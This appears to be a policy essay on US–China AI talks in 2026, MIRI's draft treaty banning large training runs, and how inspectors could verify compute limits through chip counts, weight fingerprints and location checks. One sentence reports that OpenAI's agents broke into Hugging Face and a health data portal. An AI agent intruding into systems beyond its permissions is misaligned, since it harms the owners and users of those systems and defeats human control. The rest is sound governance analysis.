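In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. Neither promise limits what either country may build. Researchers have designed much stronger agreements, including a full draft treaty. Inspectors could probably verify a ban on very large training runs. A ban on using AI for AI research would be far harder to verify, although a lead may matter most when AI is being used that way.

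### The talks of autumn 2026

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

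The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but Chinese officials still call the talks an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, so its use doesn't show that the two governments have discussed AI far beyond human ability.

China's commerce ministry says the first session of the AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This link to trade could make the dialogue fragile, because the tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Beijing also sees the dialogue as one channel among several. Asked whether it was enough for global AI governance, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing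 to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

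In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations but is much vaguer. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

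The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the promised session for 27 November, but there is no confirmation that it took place or produced anything. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, so the governments might count the summit as that session. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

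### China's proposals for global rules

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for risk-based testing, respect for national sovereignty and a greater voice for developing countries. It also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which is how Beijing describes American export controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. These proposals mostly concern access, standards and cooperation, and none of them limits how capable AI models can be.

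China has its own reasons to want safety agreements. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI threatened China's political security and made complex cyberattacks easier, naming Claude and GPT as examples (ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026)). As long as the best models are American, China has more to fear from them than from its own.

In a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent expects, so it may be the easiest next step. A global regulator is much less likely, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

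### From a warning line to a joint project

Each stronger agreement asks both countries to give up more:

| Agreement | What America gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Some secrecy about its companies' failures | Some secrecy about its companies' failures |
| Shared safety research | Methods that may also improve Chinese models | Secrecy about its models' weaknesses |
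| Limits on training or automated research | Part of the benefit of having more chips | The chance to overtake, and privacy in its data centres |
| A halt | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up |
| A joint project | Sole control of the best models and methods | An independent programme |

Incident notification is the least demanding agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says both governments would still need to make their own companies report serious incidents first, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, a health data portal. The lag hardly affects this agreement, because neither country has to slow down.

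Sharing safety research is riskier for the United States than sharing tests for dangerous abilities, because some safety research also makes models more useful. By 2025, none of the 13 top Chinese developers had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, according to Anthropic. These tests are more valuable when China's lag is short, because Chinese developers will then face the same dangers within months.

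It is harder to decide where to set limits on training. If the agreement sets a ceiling at the level of the best American model at the time, China can keep advancing until it catches up, probably in seven to 11 months. If the agreement halts all frontier training at once, the United States keeps its lead for as long as the agreement lasts. The United States should therefore prefer a halt, and China a ceiling. They would be bargaining over less than a year of progress, which is easier to concede than a lead of several years. The United States would also still have far more chips for running its models, so it would lose less from a ceiling than one would expect from test scores alone.

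The United States would give up more than China under a ban on automated AI research. In the earlier worked example, automated research increased China's lag from seven months to 16. It is America's best chance of a long lead, and the most likely way for China to fall permanently behind. China should therefore want a ban, but only if it can tell whether American companies are obeying it.

In a joint project, the two countries would build the most advanced models together. China would gain immediate access to American methods. With China seven months behind, the United States would give away less than if it were years ahead. But it would also contribute most of the chips, and neither government could easily take back the knowledge it had shared if the project collapsed.

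### MIRI's draft treaty

One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and post-training of more than 10²³. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations and let inspectors monitor them.

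Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility. Some arithmetic shows why the number is so low, assuming that a training run uses 40% of each H100's peak speed:

time to reach the limit = 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years

A company with 16 unregistered chips would therefore need about five years to reach the limit, and an extra chip or two would make little difference. The limit is strict enough that the treaty would have banned the best Chinese model of 2024, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Companies could still run existing models, so America would keep its present lead.

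A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, a training run at the limit would achieve after three years what takes 27 times as much compute today. MIRI therefore wants to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This would close the loophole, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what researchers are working on.

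MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. Its proposal is still useful for working out what verification would require, because a weaker agreement would need many of the same tools.

### Counting chips and finding sites

Inspectors would begin with the factories. Only a few companies make advanced logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent, since it allowed American inspectors to watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

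The chips that already exist are harder to count. Each country would declare its stock, and inspectors would compare the declaration with sales, customs and factory records, but these records are unreliable for smuggled chips. The gap between the lower and upper bounds of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is larger than the total Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Owners might declare more of these chips if the United States promised not to punish them.

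China would need a more accurate count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese chips. If China missed 5% of America's roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, 700,000 would be unaccounted for, more than three times DeepSeek's estimated stock. Equal percentage errors would therefore favour the country with more chips.

Satellite images and power records can reveal large sites. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 90 megawatts if it used B300s, and its cooling equipment would be hard to disguise. But sixteen H100s draw only about as much power as 20 American homes, so they could be hidden in an ordinary office building. A country that cheated could spread its chips over many small sites, though slow connections between them would make a large training run much less efficient.

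### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat parts of the recorded training to check whether the results match the fingerprints stored on a sample of chips.

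They wouldn't have to examine every chip:

chance of catching a violation = 1 − (1 − share of chips breaking the rules)^(number of chips checked)

If 1% of the declared chips were breaking the rules, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This works only if the fingerprints can't be forged, and it misses undeclared chips.

A chip can also help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server whose position is known. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Nvidia's new location software could make such checks easier for its chips. Huawei's chips would need something similar, and neither government is likely to trust security features designed by the other.

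*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends six independent layers of checks. One relies on features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The separate devices are attractive because both countries could take them apart before installing them. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these technologies.

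A limit on automated AI research would be the hardest to check, because an AI agent designing a better training method uses a chip in much the same way as one writing software for a bank. Reinforcement learning also looks like ordinary use, since it consists largely of running a model and grading its answers. Inspectors might have to read samples of the work, but those samples would contain trade secrets and customers' private data.

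Whistleblowers could reveal secret projects that technical monitoring misses. If a project employed 200 people and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But employees' decisions aren't independent, and a Chinese employee who told foreign inspectors could be punished as a spy. Automated research would also reduce the number of people who needed to know about such a project.

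### How fast inspectors must find a cheat

Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to work before a cheat gains too much. Suppose both countries have stopped frontier training, and a Chinese developer secretly continues with a tenth of its normal compute. For DeepSeek, that would be roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. If speed rises with the square root of compute, the project moves at 32% of its normal speed:

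months to draw level = lag in months ÷ speed of the secret project = 7 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 22

America would have almost two years to discover the project, persuade its allies and restart its own training. If automated research tripled the project's speed, America would have only about seven months. A short lag makes the terms of a deal easier to accept but leaves less time to react to cheating. An agreement signed before AI takes over AI research would therefore be much easier to enforce than the same agreement signed afterwards.

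*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, but suggests that advanced AI might eventually help monitor arms control by searching satellite images and shipping records for hidden data centres. Both countries would have to trust the AI doing the searching, though, and they face the same problem of trust with each other's chips.

### Whether export controls help or hinder a deal

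Anthropic argues that talks on safety are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead, because China would then have less hope of winning a race and more reason to accept limits. America could also more safely offer something in return. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be nearly all that the present relationship can support.

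The missile treaty gives this argument some historical support. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in 1983, when NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe. Four years later, the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate the whole class of weapons. Export controls would also help in practice, because inspectors would have fewer Chinese chips to find.

Opponents of export controls can reply that the controls lead Beijing to see safety proposals as another way of keeping China behind. A government that expects America to use any pause to extend its lead has little reason to accept one. Cold War history also supports their argument. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while America had a nuclear monopoly, but signed the first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after it had reached rough parity. These events had many causes, so they don't show that either pressure or parity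 produces agreements by itself.

The best practical argument made by opponents of export controls is that the controls make a future treaty harder to verify. When a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips legally, the seller knows how many it bought and could require location checks. Controls push some buyers towards smugglers and others towards Huawei, whose chips America can't easily monitor. If China also learns to make its own chipmaking tools, a treaty will have to cover an entire industry that foreigners have never inspected. But restrictions on chipmaking tools would make inspection easier if they kept the number of Chinese factories small.

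The events of November 2026 show only that export controls don't prevent agreements that commit each side to little. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and, according to Bessent, agreed on human control of military AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. An agreement to open Chinese data centres to inspectors would need far more goodwill than a spoken understanding like the one in Shenzhen.

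So far, America hasn't offered to relax its export controls in exchange for an AI deal, and they weren't up for negotiation in the September talks. It could offer to license advanced chips for data centres that accept monitoring, which would give China computing power and let inspectors see more of how China uses it. Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that older chips wouldn't be enough. Newer chips or chipmaking tools would interest it more, but those are what America least wants to sell.

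I think export controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to offer chips in exchange for inspections, and Congress may soon remove that option. If the defence bill permanently bans sales of Blackwell-class chips, a president would have to ask Congress to change the law before making that trade.
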